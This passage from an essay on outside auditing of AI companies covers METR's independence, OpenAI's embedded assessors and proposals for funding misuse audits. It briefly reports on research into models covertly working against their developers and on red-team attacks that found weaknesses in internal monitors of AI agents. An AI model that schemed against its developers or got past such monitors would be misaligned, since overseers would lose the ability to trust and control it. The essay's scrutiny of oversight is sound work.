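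With that concession, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Whether METR deserves more trust depends on its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

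Gyges (2026) finds this far too weak. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators post inside the largest banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. In the United States, national banks must pay fees that fund their main federal supervisor, but have no say over whom it sends.

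The November findings are some evidence against capture, since METR publicly contradicted the company that had given it access. The evidence is not very strong, because the main finding suited Anthropic's public position. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and White's letter says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR. A finding that lost Anthropic a large customer or delayed a product would be a much better test.

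Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an organisation that held samples of users' private conversations would be an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, the company named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their assignments:

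| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
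| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and desks but not for the work. It approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish those requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

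Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. Those results go only to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, in the unredacted report. This is a serious restriction. A main argument for putting evaluators inside companies in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a model is released.

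Apollo negotiated other protections. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. OpenAI's rules also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a delay before assessors publish some findings.

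Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

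Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules let them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press. The researchers said colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the company's reply. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The dispute is unresolved, but a cautious employee could decide to keep quiet without knowing who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

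Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which seems right, since the main readers of its findings are the people who build the models. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

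The terms on which evaluators can publish have nonetheless improved quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish under its nondisclosure agreement. In early 2026, the four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* still decided which non-public facts it could contain. By November, evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic could at least tell readers when a redaction had affected a conclusion.

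### Models and research rather than bans and referrals

Neither company has announced an audit of banned accounts, appeals or police referrals. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which concerns how models behave rather than how staff treat customers. An assessor might spend four months on that work and never see a case like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's.

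METR's role at Anthropic is broader. It covers the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and METR's staff could presumably ask how the company handles dangerous users. But Anthropic hasn't said that METR will check the numbers on its Transparency Hub. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models, their alignment and their safeguards.

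Among outside checks on AI companies, tests of safeguards come closest to examining misuse. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British government's AI Security Institute access to unreleased versions of its defences against biological misuse, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. The institute could look for ways past the defences, but its task did not include counting the users the monitors had flagged or judging what OpenAI did about them.

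In early 2026 one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. The systems they attacked monitor AI agents used inside the companies, but a tester could use planted accounts to attack the systems that flag customers in the same way.

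The evaluators' skills explain part of the gap. Someone who is good at detecting deception in a model doesn't necessarily know when police should visit a teenager. An audit of referrals would need people with experience of threat assessment, mental health and policing, and an audit of bans would need former content moderators. Accountants could check that the log was complete. METR may not want the job. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

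### Laws and proposals

New York City has enforced a law on AI audits since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether their own software is covered. A law on misuse audits could fail in the same way if it let a company decide what counts as a ban.

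California has twice considered requiring audits of the largest AI developers. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by outside firms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill in 2025.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that the state license private organisations to certify AI systems, and offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. It didn't pass that year. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a compulsory version, in which each company must buy supervision from one of several licensed private regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Private regulators could pay enough to hire experts and would compete to find better methods. But, as in Gujarat,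 companies would look for the most lenient regulator unless the government checked the regulators' work and withdrew licences from the bad ones.

The European Union has gone further with models. Its voluntary code asks developers of the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate them, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already known to be safe. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that don't cooperate. Like the companies' own arrangements, these powers mainly concern what a model can do, although the office could reasonably ask how a developer responds to misuse.

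At the US federal level, companies have so far made promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can drop such a pledge without breaking the law, and a pledge to "partner" with an evaluator lets the company choose which one. METR's 2025 submission on the government's AI action plan had recommended preparing for mandatory outside oversight of developers above a certain scale.

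### The bill

An audit of misuse figures should be cheap for an AI company. Suppose two reviewers both check 1,000 randomly chosen bans, at half an hour per ban, and 200 cases that the company decided not to refer to the police, at three hours per case. That takes 2,200 hours, or $220,000 at $100 an hour. These numbers are invented, but even ten times that cost, $2.2 million, would be only about 1% of what Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation per year, based on their plans to each invest at least $1 billion over five years.

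The Accenture partnership also shows why the source of the money matters. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Much of Accenture's business is helping companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A rule like the EU's ban on selling related services would at least raise the question of whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, even though it may do excellent work and its knowledge of how businesses use AI is valuable.

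Donor funding avoids that conflict but creates other problems. Donors can lose interest, and some may own shares in AI companies. A nonprofit that takes no fee still depends on the company for access, which may matter more to it than money. Taxpayers could pay instead, but a government that buys AI for its army and offices also has a stake in the results.

A compulsory levy on AI companies would come closest to the fund in Gujarat. The Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them, but caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI company could have hundreds of millions of users and still make a loss. A levy based on revenue or the number of users would avoid this problem.

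Somebody would also have to run the fund and appoint the auditors. The companies' trade association might favour lenient auditors, and a ministry might protect companies it relies on for defence work. Publishing the rules for assigning auditors would help a little. Having a second team reread a random tenth of the cases would help more, because it would expose lenient auditors no matter who appointed them.
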